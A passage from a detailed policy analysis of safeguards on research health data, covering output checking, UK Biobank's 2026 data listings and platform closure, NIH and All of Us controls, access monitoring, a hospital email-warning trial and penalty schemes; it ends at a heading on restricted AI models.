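Neither approach helps much with a trained AI model. A checker can count the people in a table cell, but can't tell by looking at a model's millions of weights whether it has memorised somebody's medical history.

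### How often checkers are wrong

There seems to be little published evidence on how well these limits work. Facilities can count the results that their checkers reject, but they don't know how many unsafe results the checkers miss. New Zealand's hundred or so breaches show that its checkers catch rounding errors, but not what share of them. The piecemeal download that Hafner and colleagues described went on for months, so controls can fail for a long time.

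ADR UK's environments have two people check each result, which should help. If each misses 10% of the problems independently, together they miss 1%, but both will probably miss the same difficult cases, such as a table that is unsafe only when combined with an older paper. A facility could measure how often both checkers miss a problem by adding a few unsafe tables made from invented data to the queue each month, much as the GAO tested regulators with invented companies.

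UK Biobank expects software to be more reliable and consistent than people at its scale, but gives no error rate for either. Its planned system would use AI to sort the files and pass doubtful ones to staff. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 files a month, ten of which contain participants' records, and the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff would open about 209 files instead of 10,000, and would find participants' records in nine or ten of them.

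Only about 5% of the flags would be correct, which is little better than in the earlier vetting example. But a false alarm here delays a graph by about a day, whereas a false alarm in vetting can keep an honest person out altogether. A person can also open the file and check whether the flag was correct, which nobody can do with a prediction about an applicant.

### UK Biobank's limits from 2012 to 2026

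UK Biobank changed its technical limits several times while vetting researchers in broadly the same way, so its history is the closest thing to a comparison of different limits within one vetted population.

| Period | Most participant data | Whole-genome sequences | Researchers' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Downloadable | Not yet open to researchers in general | Already on researchers' own computers |
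| September 2021 to mid-2024 | Downloadable | On the platform only | Could leave unchecked |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | On the platform only, with exemptions | On the platform only | Could leave unchecked |
| From 23 April 2026 | Platform closed | Platform closed | Nothing could leave |

For almost three years from September 2021, the same group of researchers could download diagnoses and questionnaire answers but could analyse whole genomes only on the platform. Tables of diagnoses ended up on GitHub, while the oversight committee mentions no leak of whole genomes.

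The vetting was the same, so it can't explain the difference, and the block on downloads may not explain it either. The size of the sequences may be the reason. They run to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, and UK Biobank put them on a platform because sending them out was impractical. Nobody would upload that much data by accident, and a seller on a consumer marketplace would struggle to deliver it.

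In August 2024 UK Biobank extended the block to its other data, but researchers could still export their own results unchecked. The committee believes that the data in all three Xianyu listings was exported this way, in two cases through a borrowed account.

This weakness was known before the listings came to light. A month earlier, in March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that GP records would not go onto the platform until such checks were in place, and it was already looking for a supplier. In the meantime, hospital diagnoses stayed on the platform without those checks.

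The sequence suggests that vetting left room for both accidents and theft, and that each technical limit worked only on the route it covered.

However, it is not a controlled experiment. UK Biobank introduced training in the same months, let old projects keep their files, and exempted about 200 institutions from the block after researchers who analyse scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. The number of users was also growing. Detection differed too, because anyone who wanted to sell the data in 2018 could have copied a legitimate download at home without leaving a trace on UK Biobank's systems. The sales that came to light in 2026 therefore don't show that theft had become more common.

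Checking outputs would have made the exports much harder. But the committee is too confident when it writes that a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible" once outputs are checked, because this assumes that the checks never miss anything.

### The slow reopening

When UK Biobank closed the platform, it told researchers to expect it back in early May. It later aimed for a phased return from September, with strict conditions. The conditions in UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* include an outside security assessment, a check on everything that leaves the platform, and similar controls on what researchers upload from untrusted sources. The bodies that supply health records also have to be satisfied.

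Collins set out three stages for restoring researchers' access. At first, they can analyse data but take nothing out. Next, staff check a limited number of results by hand. Finally, software takes over most of the checking.

In mid-September researchers were still waiting, and one asked on UK Biobank's forum whether they could at least continue their analyses without downloading the results. According to Caixin, Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank still needed approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. The staged reopening was under way by December, but the University of Manchester's notice of a users' meeting on 16 December doesn't give the number of researchers who are back at work.

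The software has also been delayed. In April, UK Biobank expected it around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The oversight committee's June report gives "early 2027" in its summary, but its detailed schedule puts completion between April and June 2027. If the later date is right, researchers may depend on the manual check for months.

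### What the limits cost

UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 each per year, 80 staff would cost £4 million, or about £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers on its mailing list. This is a lot for a charity, but the closure may well have wasted more work than the checking would have required. If one researcher in ten lost a month of work, the total loss would be about 238 person-years, while 80 people checking outputs from August 2024 until the closure would have used about 133. This comparison leaves out the time researchers would have spent waiting for results, and recruiting that many checkers would have been hard.

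The closure stopped analyses that were already running, and UK Biobank later gave every project an extra six months. UK Biobank also paused the release of new data, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely date for the next release.

A secure environment can also rule out some research permanently. Louise Thomas, who studies medical scans at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that her field builds models that can take months to develop and run, which isn't feasible on the platform. She expects this work to stop if UK Biobank ends the exemptions. Thomas acknowledges that she has an interest in keeping the exemption, but the committee also reported that the platform lacked suitable tools in 2024. Under an exemption, copies of the data again leave UK Biobank's control, so it has to weigh this research against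 the risk that the block was meant to remove.

In 2025, NIH instead let researchers keep their own copies but required them to store the data on computers that meet NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the US government's standards agency. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes how the rule affected Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. Lynn wanted brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, not DNA, but the study applied the rule to all its data. His university had no compliant servers, so his group lost access for two months before it found a limited, temporary workaround.

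One laboratory's experience shows that a limit can restrict people who don't need the data it was designed to protect, but not how much the rule has slowed research in general. Universities with large computing departments will also find it easier to comply than those with small ones. A secure server should make theft by outsiders harder, but it does little to stop an approved researcher from studying something NIH never agreed to.

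### Analyses that pass every check

A researcher can stay within every technical limit and still misuse the data. Suppose an analyst compares 100 traits between two groups that don't differ. At the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance. The analyst publishes only those five. Each table covers thousands of people and exposes none of them, so a checker has no reason to block it, even though the paper is dishonest.

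An output check would probably also have passed the main conclusions of Pesta's paper on race and intelligence, because they concerned large groups. Checkers could in theory refuse results because they disagree with the interpretation, but that would make them censors, and they usually see a table long before anyone writes the paper.

*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (*Nature*, 2026) gives a similar warning. It favours secure environments but acknowledges that remote access "cannot fully prevent misuse of data by authorized users", and it proposes real-time auditing and penalties as remedies.

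Participants care about this kind of misuse too. By 22 May 2026, 158 people had withdrawn from UK Biobank because of the listings, and another 109 were undecided. Earlier news reports about researchers in China using the data had led 166 people to withdraw, and reports about insurance companies had led another 31 to do so. Better data security would not have answered those people's objections, which were about who was using the data and why.

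## Monitoring: who notices misuse, and how soon

Researchers can misuse data without breaking any technical limit, so most holders also keep records of what researchers do. Those records help only if somebody looks at them, and in several of the best-known cases an outsider noticed the misuse first.

### Stopping a download or explaining it later

Monitoring can alert staff in time to stop a download, or give them a log they can use to trace it months later. All of Us, an NIH programme that is collecting health records and DNA from more than a million Americans, shows how easily a data holder can end up with only a log. Its researchers must work on a cloud platform. According to GAO, the platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme audits researchers at random.

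All of Us forbids researchers to download participants' records, but its platform did not block downloads when auditors from the US health department's inspector general tested it (HHS OIG, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, 2025). A researcher who tried to download records saw a warning that this was prohibited, but could tick a box promising to follow the rules and then download them anyway. The auditors did not check whether anyone had done so.

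The organisation that runs the platform told the auditors that its software can't distinguish participants' records from research results, so it can't block one and allow the other. NIH relies instead on tools that track the volume and nature of exported data, according to Digital Health Insights. NIH argued that a stricter approach could create "undue barriers to research", though it promised to review its controls. Without software that can make this distinction, someone has to check what a file contains after it has been downloaded.

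UK Biobank's first plan after the 2026 listings had a similar weakness. The organisation intended to limit the size of exported files and check them daily for suspicious behaviour, Digital Health reported in April. A daily check might reveal a theft within a day but wouldn't prevent it, and a size limit might not prevent it either. A table with a seven-digit code and a four-character diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes up about 6.5 megabytes, roughly the size of two phone photos. UK Biobank has since decided to check everything before it leaves the platform.

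### What the logs record and what software flags

A platform can record when and where an account logged in, which data it opened, what commands it ran and which files it moved. A login from an unfamiliar computer may point to a borrowed account, and a large file transfer may point to theft. The commands can show that someone with permission to study asthma is analysing income instead.

Publications can also reveal use outside a project's approved purpose, but much later. UK Biobank checks publications when it receives a project's annual and final reports, and by then the work may have been in print for months.

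Nobody can read every line of these logs, so software must pick out the unusual ones. This has the same base-rate problem as vetting. Suppose 5,000 researchers log in on each of 20 working days a month, and one of those 100,000 logins comes from someone using a borrowed account. If the software flags 90% of borrowed logins and 1% of the rest, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a month and usually one correct alarm.

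Combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose half of the borrowers whom the software flags also export a file within the hour, while only 1% of the honest researchers it flags do. If staff check only the flagged people who export a file within the hour, they have about ten alerts a month, but they catch the borrower only 45% of the time.

These flags are also harder to resolve than flags on files, which staff can open. To find out whether a login was genuine, staff would probably ask the account's owner, who would have good reason to say yes if they had lent someone the password. Patient people can also stay below the software's threshold, as the researchers who downloaded a dataset piece by piece over several months might have done.

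Monitoring still has an advantage over vetting because it looks for misuse that has already happened instead of trying to predict it. After a false alarm, an honest researcher also usually has to do no more than answer an email.

### How UK Biobank found out

Before April 2026, UK Biobank had one company watching its platform for unusual activity and another routinely searching the internet and dark web for exposed data. The searches missed the Xianyu listings, which were revealed by an anonymous researcher's email. There is no sign that the platform contractor flagged the exports.

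The listings were not well hidden. Once staff knew where to look, they found them within a few days, though they needed language help from colleagues at another research database, the China Kadoorie Biobank. The independent expert who reviewed the incident for UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) accepts that it is hard to build a system that reliably detects exposed data. That is fair for the internet as a whole, but regularly searching a few large marketplaces in the countries where many researchers work would have been much easier.

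Alibaba now searches for listings related to UK Biobank and removes them automatically. This should make the data harder to sell openly, but sellers can describe it in other words. Automatic removal could also destroy the kind of evidence UK Biobank used to trace the earlier exports, which included screenshots and samples from the sellers.

The missed listings also weaken an earlier reassurance. In October 2024 The Guardian reported on people who claimed to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) rejected the article, partly because a specialist search of the internet and dark web had found nothing of concern. UK Biobank also said that it had never approved any of the people named, and that the newspaper's transcript mentioned a type of file it doesn't use. UK Biobank may well have been right, but the search is weak evidence because similar searches missed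 the Xianyu listings 18 months later. People who were never approved could also have used an approved researcher's account.

Researchers had also warned UK Biobank about the weakness that the sellers later used, so it did not need better monitoring to learn of the problem. In April 2025 medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which some of the platform's users told UK Biobank that a malicious user "could trivially export data" in several ways. According to the letter, UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this.

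Stopping misuse can also take days after someone notices it. UK Biobank opened an investigation within an hour of the email on 14 April. Its chief executive was told the next afternoon, the government on 20 April and the full board on 21 April. The platform stayed open until 23 April, nine days after the email, so anyone else exporting records could have continued. The oversight committee concluded that the board should have been told sooner, and UK Biobank now aims to tell a committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.

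UK Biobank then had to get archived logs from its contractor and start working through almost two years of them. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that the committee published no analysis of how many people had used the download function, or what data they had downloaded. Such a count would be useful because, if only 50 accounts had ever exported a table with a row for every participant, UK Biobank could question all 50 account holders.

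It is also unclear how often anyone read the logs before the incident. In May 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government what the platform records about downloaded files and how often those records are audited. The health minister (Merron, 2026, *UK Biobank*) replied that the charity is independent of the government and listed the measures taken since the breach, but she did not answer either question.

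### How NIH finds out

NIH depends heavily on researchers to report themselves. In its list of 38 violations up to July 2018, NIH identifies who found the problem in only ten cases. Researchers or institutions found eight of these, and NIH found two. Both of the problems NIH found involved files that contained data they shouldn't have, not something an approved researcher had done.

Some researchers reported themselves by accident. One trainee asked NIH how to credit a dataset in a conference talk, which revealed that the talk would break a publication embargo. Others reported promptly. One researcher had uploaded restricted data to a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them, and told NIH within 24 hours of realising the mistake. Self-reporting can work when honest people notice their own errors, but it can't be expected to work for someone like Bryan Pesta, who was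 hiding his purpose.

GAO reports that NIH learned of the 40 violations it confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 from researchers' own reports, whistleblowers, and committees' reviews of requests to renew or close projects. In those reviews, committees check whether researchers followed their approved plans, credited NIH's databases, and worked only with approved people. Failing to credit a database may be the most common confirmed violation only because it is the easiest to spot in a published paper.

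NIH does not routinely inspect whether researchers encrypt the data or restrict access to their servers, and checks only when it has reason to suspect a problem. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive checks would be difficult because of the amount of research. GAO accepts that resources are limited but warns that NIH may be missing violations nobody reports. Auditing a random sample would cost far less than inspecting everyone.

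### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff opening patients' records | Monitoring software | Same day |
| Restricted NIH data on a file-sharing site | The researcher who uploaded them | Unknown, but reported within 24 hours of noticing |
| Jack Teixeira taking notes on classified material | His supervisors | Noticed while it was going on, but not fully reported |
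| Pesta's study of race and intelligence | Other scientists who read his paper | About 17 months from his first request for data to NIH's order to stop |
| Misuse of the ABCD data | A researcher who saw the claims on social media | Unknown |
| UK Biobank records on Xianyu | An anonymous researcher | Unknown |
| UK Biobank data in MUMDATA's training materials | Another anonymous researcher | Unknown |

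Other researchers noticed four of the seven cases. They know what the data look like and who should have them, and they come across papers and advertisements that a data holder would not see. Data holders could make better use of this knowledge by giving researchers an obvious, confidential way to report misuse. Both of UK Biobank's informants wanted to stay anonymous, so fear of being identified may stop others from reporting.

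However, the table includes only cases that became public, so it probably exaggerates how much of all misuse outsiders could catch. Outsiders could notice Pesta and the sellers because Pesta published a paper and the sellers advertised. Someone who sold the records privately, or looked up a former husband, would leave traces only in the logs.

### The hospital that emailed its staff

The best result for monitoring comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, by John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai, a trial of warnings to staff at a large American teaching hospital. Staff there may not open the records of relatives, friends or colleagues without written permission. The hospital later confirmed that every access its software had flagged was a violation.

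About half of the staff who were caught got an email on the night of the violation. It said that the hospital had identified them opening a record without a known work-related reason, and that this was a breach of privacy. Nobody in either group faced discipline until the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
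| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Only four of the warned staff repeated the offence, compared with 90 of the others. At the others' rate, about 88 of the warned staff would have done it again. The software was monitoring both groups, so the difference came from the quick message telling the warned staff that somebody had noticed.

Why the message worked is less clear. Some staff may not have realised they were breaking a rule, while others may have known the rule but thought nobody was checking. The email addressed both, so the trial can't show how much each mattered.

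Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the first one. Most of the repeat offenders were apparently following one person's care, perhaps a relative's, rather than browsing strangers' records. A warning can interrupt that habit, but it can't undo the first look, and it wouldn't stop a thief who needs to copy a database only once.

The trial has some weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues call it non-randomised but also write that the hospital "randomly selected" the staff who got the email, without explaining how. The gap between the groups is too large for this to matter much. The description of the statistical test refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which are unrelated to this trial, so someone probably copied it from another paper. That doesn't change the counts, but it suggests the paper wasn't checked carefully. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, a company that sells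 software for monitoring access to patient records.

Misuse was easier to detect at the hospital than it would be in a research database, because the hospital's software could check whether the person opening a record was on the list of staff treating that patient. An approved researcher usually has permission to analyse everyone in the dataset, so a research database has no equally simple test. A same-day message would probably work best for rules that software can check, such as bans on opening data outside the approved project or exporting a file that contains participants' codes.

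The message should also go only to people who have done something wrong. All of Us showed its warning to everyone who tried to download detailed records, and people who often see the same warning may learn to tick the box without reading it.

### What researchers might object to

Monitoring can expose researchers' ideas. NIH and UK Biobank already publish summaries of approved projects, but these are fairly general. A log of commands could show that a team has spent the past month on one gene, which a rival laboratory or drug company would like to know. A commercial contractor runs UK Biobank's platform, and companies as well as universities use it, so users have reason to ask who can read the logs.

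The objection is strongest when the data holder is the subject of the research. Under the EU's rules for vetted researchers, a secure research environment must keep logs of who had access. If a platform runs the environment itself and records commands, it could learn what its critics are looking for before they publish. Those critics might reasonably prefer an independent operator, given Facebook's dispute with the NYU researchers.

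Monitoring might also discourage unusual but legitimate work. Someone who runs large analyses at night or logs in while travelling will set off more alarms than a colleague who works office hours. If every alarm leads to an interrogation, researchers may avoid doing whatever triggers one. A short, polite question would do less damage, and the hospital's results suggest that even a message without punishment can be effective.

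Inoue argues that oversight after access should be proportionate, practical and open to public scrutiny. For example, a holder could tell researchers exactly what it records, have software check the logs first, and let staff see a researcher's commands only after the software flags something. It could also record who opens the logs, since the people who monitor researchers can misuse their access too.

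Some of these safeguards make misuse harder to find. Login times and file sizes reveal little about a researcher's ideas, and they may be enough to spot a borrowed account or a large export. But to detect use outside the approved purpose, someone has to know which variables the researcher is analysing, which is the information researchers most want to keep private. A data holder can partly avoid this conflict by giving each project only the variables it needs, though this rules out some exploratory work.

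Deleting logs quickly would also protect researchers, but misuse can go unnoticed for a long time. If a data holder had deleted its logs after a year, it would have had no record of Pesta's first months with the data by the time other scientists read his paper.

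## Penalties after misuse

Once the holder has used a log or an informant to identify who misused the data, it can make the researcher retake a course, ban a whole university or ask a regulator to prosecute.

### A scale with 14 steps

The Administrative Data Research Network (ADRN), the forerunner of ADR UK, gave accredited researchers access to linked government records. Its *Breaches policy and procedures* (2015) sets out an unusually detailed scale of penalties, with 14 steps for researchers. The lightest was an official warning, followed by suspension until the researcher had retrained. The heaviest was a permanent ban from ADRN, other data services and research funding.

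| Breach | First offence | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report the research's impact | Warning to 3-month suspension | Retraining to 12-month suspension |
| Less serious breach of security procedures | Warning to 2-year suspension | 1-month suspension to permanent ban |
| More serious breach of security procedures | 3-month suspension to permanent ban and loss of funding | 6-month suspension to permanent ban and loss of funding |
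| Data breach, contained | Retraining to permanent ban | 6-month suspension to permanent ban and loss of funding |
| Data breach, not contained | 6-month suspension to permanent ban and loss of funding | 12-month suspension to permanent ban and loss of funding |
| False information on an application | Permanent ban, with or without loss of funding | None listed |

Suppose an economist photographs her screen and retypes the figures at home. Within 24 hours of a report, the facility's security manager suspends her, everyone else on her project, and everyone on any project that shares a member with hers. If the manager finds a breach, the investigation should take another 72 hours, and a committee then has 48 hours to set the penalty. The whole process should take six days, although the policy allows more time if people are hard to reach. By comparison, NIH took 20 months to reach its findings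 in the Pesta case.

The committee would probably call this a serious breach of procedure, so she would lose access for at least three months. It weighs deliberate action against her and remorse in her favour. It also considers whether a suspension would have any effect, since losing access for three months matters little to someone about to go on leave. If a teammate later does the same thing, the heavier range of penalties for repeat offences can apply to the team. She can appeal if ADRN broke its own procedures, but not because she thinks the penalty is too harsh.

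Lying on an application carries the highest minimum penalty, higher even than the minimum for a leak that cannot be contained. This makes sense for a holder that relies on what applicants say about who they are and what they plan to do.

ADRN could also suspend organisations for between six months and five years. It might do so if several of an organisation's researchers caused incidents, or if the organisation shared the blame, for example by not updating its antivirus software. The minimum suspension for an organisation was a year after a contained breach but only six months after an uncontained one, which looks like a mistake.

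### How often holders punish anyone

ADRN's policy gives no figures for how often it used these penalties, and other holders publish little more.

| Penalty | Known use |
|---|---|
| Suspension | UK Biobank suspends institutions that fail to file their yearly declarations, but gives no count |
| Ban for a fixed period | NIH's most severe penalty up to 2021 was a three-year ban, in the Pesta case |
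| Permanent ban | UK Biobank threatens it for posting participants' data online, but gives no count |
| Ban on an institution | UK Biobank banned four Chinese hospitals in 2026 |
| Loss of a job | Cleveland State University dismissed Pesta |
| Civil claim | UK Biobank threatens institutions with legal proceedings, but reports none over the 2026 listings |
| Prosecution | US courts imprisoned Ahmad Abouammo and Jack Teixeira, who were employees, not visiting researchers |

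Hospitals provide better numbers, though these cover their own staff. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 of them, or 14%, to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, according to International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Some of the others did not need to be referred, because organisations need not report breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. But when a breach is handled only inside the hospital, the hospital alone decides the penalty.

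The trusts' referrals average roughly 70 a year. Yet the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) counts over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and 12 November 2026. Hospitals may have started reporting more, or the trusts' figures may leave out many organisations. The ICO's chief executive has written to more than 200 health service leaders, asking each for a personal assurance that their safeguards work.

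### Vetting as a way to make penalties possible

Vetting may be useful even if it can't predict who will misuse data. The argument goes like this:

1. Vetting gives the holder a real name and an institution that has signed a contract.
2. If someone misuses the data, the holder can trace the misuse to them.
3. The holder or the institution will then punish them.
4. Researchers know this and want to avoid the penalty, so fewer of them misuse the data.

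If every step holds, a holder could admit everyone who applied and still reduce misuse by checking their names.

UK Biobank's experience only partly supports the claim that vetting makes misuse traceable. After the Xianyu listings, vetting meant that UK Biobank could hold institutions responsible, but it had to rely on the hospitals to name a culprit, and in one case nobody has named one.

Tracing leaks to researchers has also been difficult on GitHub. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) claims that UK Biobank has no effective way to contact researchers who publish participants' data, and so has to send legal notices to the websites that host it. That seems too strong, since some researchers have removed files when UK Biobank asked. But UK Biobank evidently had trouble reaching others, because its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* required researchers to register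 their accounts on such sites by 30 April 2026. Registration lets staff match a leaked file to a person, unless that person uses an account they never registered.

For a penalty to follow, someone has to discover the misuse, trace it and act on it:

chance of a penalty = chance of discovery × chance of tracing × chance of action

Suppose the holder discovers 20% of misuse and acts on half the cases it can trace. If vetting raises the chance of tracing from 50% to 100%, the chance of a penalty doubles from 5% to 10%. If the holder discovers only 2% of misuse, the same vetting raises the chance of a penalty from 0.5% to 1%, a difference few researchers would notice. Vetting for accountability therefore does little without monitoring.

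In this sum, doubling a ban from one year to two raises the average penalty as much as doubling the chance of discovery, but people don't seem to respond to the two equally. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Much of that evidence comes from policing and prison sentences, so it may not apply exactly to academics. A professor has a career to lose, which could make even a small risk of getting caught frightening. Someone who uploads a file by accident, however, isn't weighing any risk.

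The hospital trial of same-day warnings fits Nagin's conclusion, because repeat offences fell sharply even though nobody faced discipline while it ran. UK Biobank's daily searches of code repositories might similarly persuade more people to run the checking tool before they publish.

Penalties also have to matter to the person who might misuse the data. A ban from UK Biobank takes nothing away from a temporary employee who never had access. The hospital could dismiss the employee, and a university could expel a student, but UK Biobank can do neither.

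Even if the whole argument is right, it justifies checking names, institutions and stated purposes, but not looking into a researcher's debts.

### A caution for selling medical information

Health workers in Britain are easy to identify and their employers can dismiss them, so they are a reasonable test of what accountability achieves. In March 2024 the London Clinic, a private hospital, reported a breach of medical information, which Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*, describes as an attempt to sell a royal patient's records.

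The regulator finished its criminal investigation 27 months later. In a statement of 17 June, the ICO (2026) said that a former healthcare professional had deliberately misused highly sensitive information and offered to disclose it for money. The ICO gave the person a formal caution, which officially records an admitted offence but is not a conviction. It called the caution "appropriate and proportionate" and found no failings at the organisation serious enough for enforcement.

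The offence comes under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. *Employee receives caution for obtaining and attempting to sell medical records*, by the law firm JMW, explains that the section covers people who knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Selling such data, or trying to, is also an offence.

A caution seems light for trying to sell a patient's medical information, and more than two years is a long wait for it. The published statement doesn't explain why a caution was sufficient, so it is hard to judge whether the regulator was too lenient. Still, a hospital worker tempted by a newspaper's money might conclude that the law is not much of a threat. The threat to their career is probably greater, but the case can't show how many workers it has deterred, because people who are deterred don't appear in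 any record.

### Bans and inquiries after the Xianyu listings

UK Biobank acted much faster. It had banned four hospitals by 1 June 2026, less than seven weeks after the anonymous email. The report by UK Biobank's oversight committee gives no end date for the bans.

| Institution | Link to the data | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Source of the data in one listing | Banned, with all its projects to close |
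| Tongji Hospital | Source of the data in another listing | Banned, with all its projects to close |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital | Its project's identifiers appeared in a screenshot | Banned, though UK Biobank may reconsider |
| China-Japan Union Hospital | Collaborated on the Beijing project | Banned, though UK Biobank may reconsider |
| Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Its project had received the dataset on offer with the screenshot | Asked to explain; no ban reported |
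| Soochow University | Its project's data appeared in a company's training materials | Told to have the data removed and explain; no ban reported |

The bans do not match the evidence closely. UK Biobank banned the two hospitals connected with the screenshot before it knew how the identifiers had got there, but it reported no ban on the hospital whose project had received the dataset. Suspending all three during the investigation would have been easier to defend than banning two. UK Biobank may have felt it could not reverse a penalty that ministers had already announced, though that is a guess.

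Punishments may become harsher. The committee recommended a review of "more extensive sanctions on researchers", and Caixin reported in November that UK Biobank would punish violations more strictly. Collins has warned researchers that UK Biobank will apply sanctions if they post participants' data with their code. Earlier uploads led to many requests for removal, but UK Biobank doesn't appear to have published how many of the researchers responsible lost access.

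The ICO has made two sets of inquiries. UK Biobank notified it of the listings on 17 April, received questions four days later and answered them by the deadline of 5 May. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators also contacted UK Biobank. UK Biobank says they were asking whether somebody else had committed a section 170 offence, and were not investigating UK Biobank itself. The ICO does not appear to have announced the outcome of either inquiry.

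Section 170 covers only personal data, so a prosecution would depend on whether the records qualify. medConfidential points out that the inquiry would be very short if they clearly did not. But investigators may have opened it partly to settle that question, so its existence doesn't show that the records qualify. A prosecutor would have to show that the records are still about identifiable people, which is awkward for UK Biobank because it reassures participants by stressing how hard they are to identify.

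Other bodies could penalise UK Biobank or change the terms on which it operates. UK Biobank reported the incident to the Charity Commission, the charity regulator, on 24 April. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* describes an investigation into whether the project's ethics approval had been seriously breached. The authority also defended researchers, saying those responsible "do not reflect the behaviour of the overwhelming majority".

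medConfidential thinks that UK Biobank's own leaders should face consequences, and it wants most of the board and all the current executives to resign. It has a point about incentives. If only researchers face penalties, a holder has less reason to pay for output checks before something goes wrong. But a large fine would come out of a charity's research budget, so it would hurt participants' interests too.

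### Copies that nobody can recall

A ban can't retrieve the copies a researcher already has. UK Biobank let roughly 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 of them had still not confirmed deletion by June 2026. medConfidential concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. The true failure rate may be higher, because some of the 1,500 still had active projects and did not yet have to delete anything. If there were 300 of these, the failure rate would be 58% (700 of the remaining 1,200).

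The number could also grow. About 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026, and the last of them must delete their copies by April 2027. Most institutions exempt from the download block may keep their copies until the end of 2026.

UK Biobank's reminders to institutions to confirm deletion apparently had little effect. Requiring them to do so before they return to the platform is a stronger threat, and Collins has said that UK Biobank will write to a lead person at each institution to organise this. The threat should work on a university with a dozen active projects, but a company that finished its only study in 2019 has no reason to reply.

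The new rule could also lead institutions to confirm falsely that data are gone. For example, a university that wants its access back might be unable to find a postdoc who left in 2021 with a copy on her laptop, and declare the data gone anyway. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit institutions, but finding nothing on the university's servers wouldn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

Penalties are harder to enforce across borders. To win damages from a hospital in China, UK Biobank would have to sue there, or win in Britain and persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Either could take years, and neither would remove any copies of the data. UK Biobank did hire a Chinese law firm, but to watch the listings and send removal notices. Alibaba took the listings down with support from the British and Chinese governments, which a smaller data holder might not have been able to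 get. Criminal charges are also hard to enforce abroad. The United States charged Ali Alzabarah, the former Twitter employee, but he is presumably in Saudi Arabia.

Contracts have some force abroad because the threat of losing access works in any country. The Chinese investigators answered UK Biobank's letters within weeks. But the threat is weakest against someone who already has all the data they want.

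### Punishing a whole institution

The threat of a ban on a whole hospital gives managers a reason to supervise, and gives colleagues a reason to object when someone lends out a password.

The ban also affects people who did nothing wrong. medConfidential puts UK Biobank's total at around 7,000 projects, or roughly five per institution, so banning an institution over one project would stop about four others on average, and many more at a large university. The Second Xiangya Hospital belongs to Central South University, which has approved projects of its own. UK Biobank asked the university to make sure the hospital complied, but did not report banning the university. That seems sensible, but it shows that the boundary of an "institution" can be arbitrary.

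Collective bans may also discourage people from reporting misuse. Imagine a professor who learns that a student has used a colleague's login. If she tells UK Biobank, her whole hospital may lose access. If she says nothing, UK Biobank will probably never find out. Leaving aside her conscience and her legal duties, reporting is in the hospital's interest only if

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty if discovered

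ADRN's suspensions for organisations range from six months to five years. If a hospital would be banned for six months for reporting misuse and five years for hiding it, reporting gives the shorter expected ban when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the ban is five years either way, hiding the misuse gives the shorter expected ban unless discovery is certain.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how large either effect is. Events in 2026 give some reason to worry that penalties discourage reporting. The Beijing investigator helped UK Biobank trace the dataset, and the investigators at the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals admitted that their accounts had been misused. UK Biobank banned all three hospitals, and an investigator elsewhere who reads about this may decide to say less. All three investigators cooperated, though, so the risk of a ban doesn't deter everyone. But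 they were answering letters about evidence UK Biobank already had, which is easier than volunteering a problem nobody else has noticed.

Because NIH relies so heavily on researchers to report their own mistakes, it stands to lose more than most data holders when they don't. Such a holder could promise in advance that institutions that report a breach promptly will keep their other projects, and ban institutions that conceal one. ADRN's rules partly follow this approach. They suspend connected projects at once but aim to decide within a day whether there was a breach. They also raise the penalty for researchers who don't help the investigation, but don't promise a lower one for those who come forward.

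UK Biobank could use its reopening to test whether the threat of losing access makes institutions look after their data better. It could count how many of the 700 confirm deletion now that their access depends on it, and audit a random sample of them. If most confirm and the audits find few forgotten copies, the threat probably worked. If the audits find many copies, the threat mainly led institutions to sign the form without checking that they had deleted everything.

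## Restricted AI models: what the record shows so far

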